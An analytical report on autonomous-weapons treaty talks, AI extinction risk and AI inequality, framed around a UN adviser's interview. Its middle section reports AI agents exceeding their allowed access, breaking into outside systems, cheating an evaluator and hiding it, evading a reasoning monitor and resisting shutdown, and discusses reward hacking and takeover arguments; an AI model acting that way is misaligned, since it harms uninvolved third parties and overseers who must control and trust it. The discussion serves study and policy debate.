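| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
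| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

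By 2 a.m., the majority had dropped the promise of a binding text. Russia still refused to agree, reportedly because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", though the second phrase comes from the CCW's full title. Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation lacked instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The members adopted the final version shortly after 4 a.m.

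The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called the result a significant achievement in a deeply divided world. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

The members have made some progress. In 2021 they agreed to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 to formulate "elements". They have now agreed to write the whole instrument by a set date. "Elaborate" is also a stronger verb than it sounds. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. The Assembly passed the resolution by 79 votes to 60 over American and European objections, and in December 2024 it adopted the finished convention, which binds the states that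 join.

That committee, however, had a mandate to write a convention, while the negotiators in Geneva may produce only voluntary guidelines. The members must adopt any protocol by consensus, so either Russia or the United States can veto it in 2028. The cybercrime vote also weakens Russia's claim to be defending consensus as a principle, because Russia accepted a simple majority when it wanted a treaty that many Western governments opposed.

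### The case for a treaty

Most supporters want a treaty much like the ICRC's proposal. They would ban autonomous weapons that people cannot properly control, often ban those that target people as well, and limit the rest. Guterres, the ICRC, the seven countries behind the October proposal and Stop Killer Robots all favour binding rules, and Pope Leo XIV has also called for them.

Their best argument is that existing law leaves each army to set its own numerical limits, such as how long a drone may search. An army that sets careful limits by itself may also put itself at a disadvantage. If only one side keeps a radio link so that it can cancel attacks, it will lose drones to jamming while its enemy's drones keep flying. A common rule removes that disadvantage if both sides obey it.

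The other reason is time. Alexander Kmentt heads the disarmament department of Austria's foreign ministry, which has led much of the campaign. In *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), he argues that widespread adoption is imminent, because armies want the speed and efficiency of these weapons and expect to lose fewer soldiers. He expects costs to fall and the weapons to spread to conflicts worldwide. Once an army has trained its soldiers and planned its battles around a weapon, it will be much more reluctant to give it up.

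Opponents reply that nobody could verify compliance with such a treaty, since a remotely piloted drone may become autonomous when a soldier changes a setting. This is a real weakness, but the 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, and armies have largely kept to it. Some evidence also survives an attack, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, though armies can encrypt their code and a treaty would give them another reason to do so.

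China supports a ban that would change very little. In 2018 it told the expert group that it favoured a protocol against using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not against developing them. Its description covered only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, that kill indiscriminately and that learn on their own beyond what people expect. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. The launcher-hunting drone, with its fixed software and two-hour timer, would be legal. This position lets China side with the treaty's supporters while its industry keeps building autonomous weapons. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an analysis from a Canadian think tank, puts China far ahead of the United States in some areas of capability.

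Ukraine has the most to lose from a rule that only one side obeys, because it is short of soldiers and needs drones that keep working when Russian jammers cut their links. It was not among the five states that voted no in October 2026. Article 7 of the CCW gives Ukraine a safeguard that gets little attention. A protocol binds its parties in their relations with each other, and in their relations with an outsider only if the outsider accepts and applies it. If Ukraine joined and Russia did not, the protocol would not limit the drones that Ukraine sends against Russian forces. That makes it easier for Ukraine to join, but it also means the protocol would do little in the war where people need it most.

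### The case for relying on existing law

Russia holds that the law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons and that each state should apply it through its own legal reviews. India has long taken a similar view. It calls a binding treaty premature and warns that new rules could widen the technological gap between countries. That concern has some force for India because export controls have restricted its access to nuclear technology in the past.

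There are reasonable arguments against a new treaty banning autonomous weapons. The general rules on attacks already bind commanders, even when software searches for the targets. A treaty would have to define the banned weapons, and a definition that covers a drone searching farmland may also cover ship defences that have protected crews for decades. Engineers will keep changing what the weapons can do, but amending a treaty takes years. A list of forbidden weapons might also weaken the general rules, because an army could claim that anything not on the list is allowed. And if autonomous drones prove to hit fewer civilians than rockets do, a ban made in 2028 could lead to more civilian deaths in 2035.

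Most of these points favour a carefully written treaty over a crude one. Negotiators can exempt missile defences and confirm that the older rules still apply. The more serious problem with relying on existing law is that outsiders cannot check whether governments follow it, because governments need not publish their weapons reviews. If Russian lawyers reviewed the Molniya before it flew to Zaporizhzhia without an antenna, nobody outside the government knows what they concluded.

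### The case for voluntary standards

The United States also considers existing law sufficient, but it has put more effort into voluntary commitments. In 2023 it launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which more than 50 states endorsed. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on the same subject, known as REAIM. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* describes the summits as an important bridge and recommends that middle powers continue them whether or not the United States and China take part.

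Voluntary standards are quick to write and easy to revise. They can cover details of testing and training that would be out of place in a treaty, and they can attract governments that would never ratify one. Ratification in the United States requires the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so a president who signed a strict protocol might well fail to get it ratified. Standards can also become law if enough armies follow them because they believe they must.

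But voluntary rules work only as long as governments want them to, and the American government's interest has faded. CIGI quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promising "maximum lethality, not tepid legality" in September 2025. The think tank also says that the United States and China are both abandoning initiatives meant to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare. Before the November conference, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Drones changed the war in Ukraine in less time than that. The main advantage of voluntary rules is that governments can adopt them quickly, and a government that wants five years to write them gives that up.

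### What Gill's words meant in Moscow

In Kommersant's summary, Gill believes states can already rely on humanitarian law. The newspaper's readers could conclude from this that states don't need a treaty, which is their own government's policy and what Russian diplomats have argued in Geneva for years.

Guterres and the ICRC also insist that existing law applies, but they treat it as the minimum armies must follow while governments write something stricter. Gill's remark that states need not wait for new standards fits this view slightly better, because it implies that new standards are expected. His appeal to the Martens clause does not settle whether he shares it, even though campaigners use the clause to argue for a treaty.

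Both camps could therefore quote Gill with approval. That was convenient, because the interview appeared on 12 October 2026, five weeks before a conference that needed Russia's consent. If delegates were right that the Russian team lacked instructions to accept negotiations, the officials who could have changed those instructions worked in Moscow, which Gill had just visited. If he wanted their cooperation, he had reason not to embarrass his hosts in a newspaper there, and the talks were outside his office's remit anyway.

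Gill's job is better evidence of his view on a treaty than his words are. He serves a Secretary-General who has demanded a binding treaty since 2023, and a senior adviser who opposed that policy would not normally say so in public. He more likely accepts the policy than shares Russia's view. India's long opposition to a treaty doesn't show what he thinks, since he now works for the UN. Still, going by what was printed, he did not ask Russia to accept a treaty while he was there, even though its refusal and that of the United States were about to decide the matter.

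### A treaty without the great powers?

The CCW last banned a new kind of weapon in 1995, and it adopted its latest protocol, on clearing explosives left behind by wars, in 2003. In October 2026, Belgium warned that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would badly damage confidence in the convention. After the conference, Løvold concluded that states that are serious about the problem must now go elsewhere. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that governments should at least be ready to do so.

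A government that supports a treaty could invite others to negotiate it at a separate conference that decides by majority, as Canada did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and Norway for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Supporters could also go through the General Assembly, which launched the talks on the 2017 nuclear ban. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace group, thinks none of the available routes offers much certainty.

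The mine ban shows what such a treaty can achieve and where it fails. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out, but the members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines and open trade in them largely ceased, so the ban affected far more countries than critics had expected. But Russia laid mines across Ukraine on a vast scale, and in 2025 the members that most feared a Russian attack moved to free themselves from the ban. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, and Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations.

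An autonomous weapons treaty without Russia would probably follow the same pattern. It could stop members from exporting the weapons, and it might require their soldiers to refuse to help with American operations that use them, which would put some pressure on the United States. It would not have protected the people outside the apartment building in Zaporizhzhia from the drone. Export controls might not have stopped the drone either, since Russia built it around a Western computer.

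Powerful states are also more likely to obey a limit when they give up little by doing so. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, contrasts the success of the ban on blinding lasers with failed attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. Armies lost little by forgoing blinding lasers, because they had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy. A 1936 agreement required submarines to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. This meant surfacing, which exposed the submarine to attack and removed the reason for using one. Within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered its submarines to ignore the rule.

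A requirement that every drone keep a working radio link looks worryingly like the submarine rule, because it defeats the purpose of autonomy wherever jamming is heavy. Armies would lose much less from limits on the area and duration of a search. A drone that hunts launchers for two hours in open country is still useful, and its commander already has military reasons not to send it over a motorway. A ban on targeting people falls between the two. Armies would give up a good deal, since soldiers are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine, but the public would understand this ban more easily than any other part of the treaty.

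Even if Russia or the United States blocks the result of the two years of talks in the CCW, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the text to the UN General Assembly in 2028. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did this after Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a UN conference from adopting it by consensus in March 2013. The General Assembly adopted the treaty within days by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined seven years later, and the United States signed but renounced its signature in 2019. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could do the same only if they have a text worth voting on, so negotiators will have to resist weakening it for the sake of a consensus they may never reach.

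## Could AI destroy humanity on its own?

People built, armed and launched every weapon described so far. Gill told Kommersant that he does not think AI can destroy humanity "by itself", a phrase that could mean several things.

AI may never have an aim that requires getting rid of people. A chess program does not want to hurt anyone, and a far more capable program might not either. To test this, researchers have to find out what aims AI systems pursue after training, which may differ from what their developers intended.

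Gill may have meant instead that AI is dangerous only when people misuse it. A dictator or a reckless company could use it to cause a catastrophe, but the fault would be theirs. Judging that claim requires knowing who made the important choices when AI systems did harm.

Or he may have meant that software cannot kill anyone unless people connect it to weapons, power grids or other dangerous machinery. In that case it matters how much an AI system can get hold of without permission.

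He could be right about one of these and wrong about the others. For example, an AI system might develop a terrible aim but have no means of pursuing it. His remark fits all three, so evidence about AI can't show which he meant.

### The UN debate in September

The interview appeared less than a month after the UN's most intense debate on the subject. On 16 September 2026, Guterres told reporters that the world faced "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). Guterres, who is Gill's superior, therefore put loss of control on the same list as the danger that Gill ranks first.

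The two men do not necessarily disagree. In AI research, an existential threat is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Inequality alone would hardly do that, so Guterres was probably using the term more loosely, to mean a very serious threat.

He spoke after two weeks of alarming statements from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that the people building AI thought it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in developing more powerful models. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported the idea, according to Sputnik's *Guterres Names AI Control-Loss Among Current Existential Threats Facing Humanity* (2026).

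On 21 September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on what happened when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Gill coordinates its secretariat but does not direct its scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. He must have known of the brief when he spoke in Moscow three weeks later, and he was free to disagree with it.

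An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks, using tools such as a web browser, without a person directing each step. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents on cybersecurity exercises. The agents bypassed restrictions on their network access and communicated between test runs meant to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel relied on disclosures by both companies, wider research, and an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen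 Is Happening* points out that METR's investigation was meant to be brief and to answer specific questions, without looking for root causes.

The panel offers two interpretations. The default is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The "more insidious and grave concern" is that today's training may give agents goals that nobody assigned, and that such agents may break safety rules they have recognized and hide what they did. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three were now present together in a real system.

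The panel is much less confident about the future and does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. It says only that stopping these agents does not prove that people can control more capable ones, and that uncertainty is not evidence of safety. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes the brief's passage on extinction, which says that some experts consider it plausible, others consider it "highly unlikely", and "no reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available". The press release uses stronger language, and its statement that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" goes further than one series of incidents can support.

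News coverage made the brief sound more precise than it was. In the Associated Press story *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, Borenstein (2026) wrote that the brief warned of a "slight but real potential" of catastrophic and irreversible harm. "Slight" is a rough estimate of probability, which the panel had declined to give.

The panel's definition of loss of control is also broad enough to include a local, temporary failure, and OpenAI's test arguably met it while it lasted. The end of humanity would be a far larger event, and someone could accept all the panel's findings and still think it impossible.

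On the day the brief was released, a reporter asked panel members about Coxon's warning. Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, complained that people had long treated AI risk either as the end of everything or as something that hardly matters. Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", which experts still disagree about. He added that shouting very loudly invites others to shout back.

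The next day, in his farewell address to the General Assembly, Guterres said that "killer robots must have no place in our future". Less than an hour later, Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and mocked people who say "that AI is going to kill us all". Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that one had turned the issue into a science-fiction film and the other into a nonissue.

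Gill's October remark fits the tone Barral and Ressa wanted. It is also a stronger claim than any of these panel members made, because none of them said that AI could not destroy humanity.

### The argument for a catastrophe

The case for taking extinction seriously has five steps:

1. Companies will build AI systems that plan and act better than people in most kinds of work, and will let them operate with little supervision.
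2. Developers will not reliably know what aims these systems have acquired in training.
3. Some systems will have aims that conflict with what people want, and will gather resources and resist being switched off in order to achieve them.
4. People will not notice this, or will not manage to stop it in time.
5. The systems will gain enough power over the physical world to kill everyone, or to take control away from people for good.

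Suppose a software company trains an agent by rewarding it for every test its code passes. Sometimes the agent passes by altering the test instead of fixing the code, which researchers call reward hacking. Engineers penalize this when they catch it, so training favours both agents that don't cheat and agents that cheat without getting caught. Nobody at the company wanted a deceptive program, but they rewarded test results because honesty is harder to measure.

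An agent like this is a nuisance today, but it would be much more worrying if it were far more capable and controlled the company's servers. It would score higher if the engineers never looked closely, and nothing if they shut it down. More computing power and less interference would help it, as they would help a system with almost any other goal. This is why many researchers expect very different AI systems to take similar dangerous steps, a tendency they call instrumental convergence.

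The evidence is strongest for the early steps. In its preliminary report in July, the panel predicted that agents would soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks, according to UN News (2026). The best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The panel also found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", as the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reported, and noted that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. But the last two steps involve systems nobody has built, so the argument for them rests on reasoning about what people and machines would do.

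### Would an AI system have such an aim?

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model's task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

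The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took these statements more or less at face value. Its researchers then re-ran the model from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real hardly changed the model's actions, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no permission.

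Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and had been reckless in pursuing their task. But it found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. If that is right, the models went too far in doing what people had asked, and these cases support the view that AI does not develop hostile aims.

The OpenAI case supports that view less well, because its agents communicated between runs and tried to hide their cheating. Bengio and his colleagues see this as a sign that the agents had goals nobody assigned. The agents could also have been reward hacking within the exercise, with no aim outside it. Neither company is a neutral judge of its own product. METR has agreed to examine Anthropic's four incidents as well, with access to staff and a wider set of records.

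Some critics reject the search for aims in AI systems. Tucker and colleagues argue that an AI agent's written reasoning shows only what text is plausible given its training and the context, and that nobody should read intentions into it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The panel partly anticipated this objection by noting that words such as "goal" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour.

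The critics are right about the texts, and Anthropic conceded this when it expressed regret about its first report. But in the experiments with edited evidence, researchers change a model's surroundings and record what it does, so the results don't depend on believing what it writes. The argument for catastrophe doesn't require a mind either, just as a chess program will take an opponent's queen without wishing to win in any human sense.

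How long an aim persists matters more. Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and each model worked on one exercise. To take over anything important, an AI system would probably have to pursue an aim for months while people gave it other work. No AI system is known to have done this in the incidents of 2026, so Gill is probably right if he was talking about today's models. That becomes less certain as companies assign longer tasks. A model told to run a business for a year could do lasting damage without a secret aim if it were as reckless as Mythos 5 was.

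### Would people have to misuse it?

Tucker and colleagues think the panel misread what happened at OpenAI. They argue that the system did what its makers built it to do. The company, they say, gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced the rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They call this corporate misbehaviour and want courts to hold companies liable for it. Salvaggio (2026) had made a related complaint in July in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objecting that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it, even though the panel's own report traces harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions".

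Gill has spoken of AI in a similar way. In a statement on the July report, which the United Nations published, he said that AI "will not close divides by itself", because the benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data. If he used "by itself" in the same sense in Moscow, he was saying that AI's effects depend on how people use it. But this is weak evidence, since the phrase is common and the July statement was about benefits.

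The claim risks being true by definition. People build, train and switch on every AI system, so no disaster could be the work of AI alone. People also build and run chemical plants, but that does not make an explosion less dangerous to those living nearby.

The claim is more substantive if it means that a catastrophe requires someone who wants one, but the 2026 incidents are evidence against that. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how dangerous their models were, as safety advocates ask companies to do. None of them meant to attack a stranger's computers, but carelessness was enough to cause the incidents. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if it had isolated the tests from the internet as intended.

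If careless people are the problem, liability should help, because a company that has to pay for damage will spend more to prevent it. Tucker and colleagues add that governments can act on this ground without settling a disputed question about extinction. Liability is a sensible way to deal with break-ins, but it would work less well for a very large disaster. According to the brief, losses could be too big for a single firm to cover, and a company that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it has little financial reason to prevent even greater damage.

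### What could it do without weapons?

Physical constraints are the most obvious obstacle to AI causing human extinction. AI runs on computers in buildings that need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people supply all of these. An AI system that killed the workers at its power stations would soon lose power. Killing everyone is also much harder than killing a great many people. About eight billion people are spread across every continent and thousands of islands, and some are always at sea, including in submarines. Europe's population recovered after the Black Death killed at least a third of it.

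One reply is that an AI system can pay, persuade or trick people into doing physical tasks for it. In Anthropic's most serious case, the model needed an email address to register an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for a way to pay for a number and failed, then found an email provider that did not require one. The obstacle was trivial, but the model got around it without help. Getting control of a factory or a laboratory would be far harder, and people there would have many more chances to become suspicious.

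Another reply is that people will give AI control of dangerous systems anyway. Armies are already building drones that nobody can call back, and may come to rely on automated systems in a crisis. If Gill meant that AI could not destroy humanity unless people gave it the means, he may be right, but that is reassuring only if people refuse to provide them. The UN panel can't tell governments how likely people are to refuse, because its mandate covers only non-military uses of AI.

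An AI system that depended on human workers might also wait, because it would do better to cooperate until robots could replace them. Years of good behaviour would therefore not prove that it was safe. This is logically possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because its supporters can count both good and bad behaviour as evidence for it. They would need a way to tell a harmless system from one that is waiting, for example by examining its internal workings. Anthropic tried this for the Mythos 5 incident, and the results only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

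Many people who worry about loss of control do not think it has to end in extinction. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on how to do good with their careers, lists a global catastrophe within one to ten years as a possible result, and "perhaps" permanent human disempowerment. People would then still be alive but could no longer decide their own future. The physical obstacles are a good reason to doubt that AI could kill everyone soon, but a weaker reason to doubt disempowerment, because a system that runs banks, armies and power grids on people's behalf would not have to kill anyone to stay in charge.

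### Could people stop it?

People stopped OpenAI's agents, but nobody intervened to stop Anthropic's models. One of them ended its attack when it worked out that its surroundings were real, and the company discovered the incidents only later, by searching its test records. Anthropic has since found that newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models always correctly stated first that they were in a simulation, so the improvement may not carry over to real systems.

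People will also have powerful AI on their side. A bank can use one model to detect intrusions by another, and a government could cut off a data centre's electricity. A lone AI system would have to overcome all of these defences at once, including other AI systems with no reason to help it.

Slow detection is one of two weaknesses that the 2026 cases show in these defences. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed an incident from January, which staff found only in August. They then searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity. At OpenAI, the agents' activity began in May, and the company confirmed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported a break-in.

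The other weakness is that a capable system can mislead whatever is monitoring it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning included an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted it. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5 wrote this to fool a monitor. A system that did so deliberately would presumably be harder to catch. The UN panel raised this concern when it questioned whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

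The defenders may still win, but they have to improve at least as fast as the models, and Anthropic itself says that monitoring becomes harder as models advance.

### What the experts' numbers rest on

Experts' estimates differ widely. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030 at zero. Evan Hubinger, who heads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, gave a personal estimate above 10 per cent within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), though he considers current models low-risk. Huang sells the chips that a slowdown would affect most, and Hubinger has spent years studying how AI could go wrong, so both might be biased towards their answers.

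The two estimates cover different periods, so they are not direct opposites. If Hubinger's risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 4 of the 10 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, and Huang would disagree. Both could be right if dangerous systems arrive only in the 2030s.

No one can calculate such a figure from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, because AI has never destroyed a civilization. Some forecasters break the argument into steps instead. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He gave each of six steps a probability, on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened, and multiplied them:

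0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The result was about 5 per cent, and he later raised it to more than 10. The two figures of 0.40 were the probability that systems with the right aims would be much harder to build than systems with the wrong ones, and the probability that the failures would grow until people lost all power. Changing both to 0.20 would give a result of about 1 per cent, and changing both to 0.60 would give about 12. No experiment has shown which values are right, so two careful people can agree on most of the argument and still reach results that differ tenfold.

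Surveys combine many such judgements but do not make them more reliable. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5 per cent. Other participants, chosen at random, estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the wording must have influenced the answers.

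Skilled forecasters have not settled the question either. In a 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while forecasters with a record of accurate short-term predictions put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates barely converged. Both the survey and the tournament are also dated, because the participants answered before anyone had seen the AI agents of 2026.

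Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy. They are right that a government should not base a law on the difference between 3 and 5 per cent. But the estimates show that many well-informed people think the chance is too high to ignore. In a world of eight billion people, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million deaths on average. That calculation depends on the same unreliable probabilities, but anyone who dismisses the danger also needs evidence that the chance is far below one in a thousand.

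Bengio has changed how he speaks about whether AI could destroy humanity. In February 2025 he said he was most scared by "the possibility that humanity could disappear within 10 years", but gave no probability, according to Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). Nineteen months later, as co-chair of a panel that speaks to every government, he asked for a rational discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

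### Who is vulnerable, and when?

Gill prefers to ask who is vulnerable to AI, and says that arguments over time horizons distract from this. The tournament's results support his view, since months of argument about the future settled very little. Other harms are already happening. The panel's July report linked AI systems that flatter users and reinforce their beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including deaths, and described criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks. According to UN News, many of the harms fall disproportionately on already disadvantaged people. A health ministry can identify which hospitals a cyberattack would leave helpless without knowing when one will happen.

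But if officials ask who is vulnerable, loss of control should also be on the list. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests, and neither did the owners of the 15 systems that installed Claude's package. The brief says that AI failures can cross borders and that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to recognize every pattern. A small country with no AI laboratory and few security specialists cannot inspect the models tested elsewhere, but its hospitals and banks may use the same software libraries as everyone else. This risk would therefore rank higher under Gill's method than he ranked it in Moscow.

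Qinghua Lu, an AI engineering expert on the panel, pointed out that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity learned to manage danger through incident reports, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. After a plane crash, investigators study what happened and airlines fix their other aircraft. This works because a crash leaves the rest of the world intact. Fixing the problem afterwards would not work if people permanently lost control of an AI system, because they could no longer add an off switch. Some safeguards therefore have to exist before the danger does, so it matters how much time is left to build them.

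If governments need six years to agree on inspections of advanced AI and train the inspectors, they are already a year late for dangerous systems that are five years away, but they have time to study the matter first if those systems are twenty years away. Six years may be optimistic, given that talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than twelve years without producing a binding rule. Gill's joke about angels on a pin may well fit a dispute over whether the danger will arrive in 2031 or 2032, but the difference between five years and twenty determines whether governments need to start now.

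AI capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Waiting for better evidence is therefore risky, because proof of a severe danger might come only when it is too late to prepare. But acting early can also be a mistake. A long slowdown could delay new medicines, and it might lock in the lead of the countries and companies that already have the best models, which is the outcome Gill fears most.

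The timing matters more when a safeguard is expensive. Companies can isolate their tests from the internet and report break-ins by their agents at little expense, and both measures would be worth having even if nothing worse ever happened. The global slowdown that Amodei called for would cost far more, and governments could not decide whether it was worth the expense without some idea of how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it might come.

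## Does AI widen inequality?

Inequality between countries and inequality within them can move in opposite directions. From about 1990, China's growth narrowed its gap with rich countries, while incomes within China became more unequal. AI could have a similar effect. Gill told Kommersant that he fears both kinds of inequality, and the evidence for each is quite different.

### Who owns the machines, and who uses them

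A few companies in two countries own most AI hardware. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in a large sample of AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, found that 100 companies account for more than 40 per cent of the world's business spending on research and development. Most of them are American or Chinese, according to UN Geneva (2025).

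AI use is much more widespread. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. The estimate is based on data from Microsoft's software, adjusted for devices that run other software. The second-quarter figures come from iFeng's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news item about Microsoft's next update.

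| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the North and the South as widening, and in percentage points it is. But the ratio has hardly changed, because use grew by about 26 per cent in the North and 24 per cent in the South over the whole period. Poorer countries are failing to catch up, which is a milder problem than falling further behind.

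*The Next Great Divergence*, a report by the UN Development Programme, puts nearly 70 per cent of the world's 1.2 billion AI users in developing countries. That is less than the Global South's share of working-age people, which is about 80 per cent when calculated from Microsoft's figures. The gap between the richest and poorest countries is much wider. In some rich economies two in three people use AI tools, compared with about one in twenty in many low-income countries.

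These surveys of use probably understate the difference in benefits, because a student who asks a chatbot one question and an engineer who has AI agents writing code all day both count as users.

### From the power socket to the profits

Microsoft also estimates how many people get past each obstacle on the way to using AI:

| Share of the population | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Has electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
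| Uses the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Has basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Uses generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

The gap between North and South is widest in internet access. Among people with electricity, 92 per cent are online in the North and 74 per cent in the South. Of those online, 78 per cent have basic digital skills in the North and 73 per cent in the South. Of those with these skills, 39 per cent use AI in the North and 32 per cent in the South.

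If the South had the North's internet connections and skills, and its skilled people used AI at the same rate as now, about 22 per cent of its population would be users. That would close nearly three fifths of the gap. The calculation is rough, since the rows come from different sources and some people may use AI without the skills in the third row, but it suggests that better connections and training would leave a good part of the gap open. Many AI systems work less well in local languages, and fewer people in the South have office jobs in which to use them. Price matters too, since a year's subscription at $20 a month costs almost a quarter of annual output per person in Lesotho, but less than 0.3 per cent in the United States.

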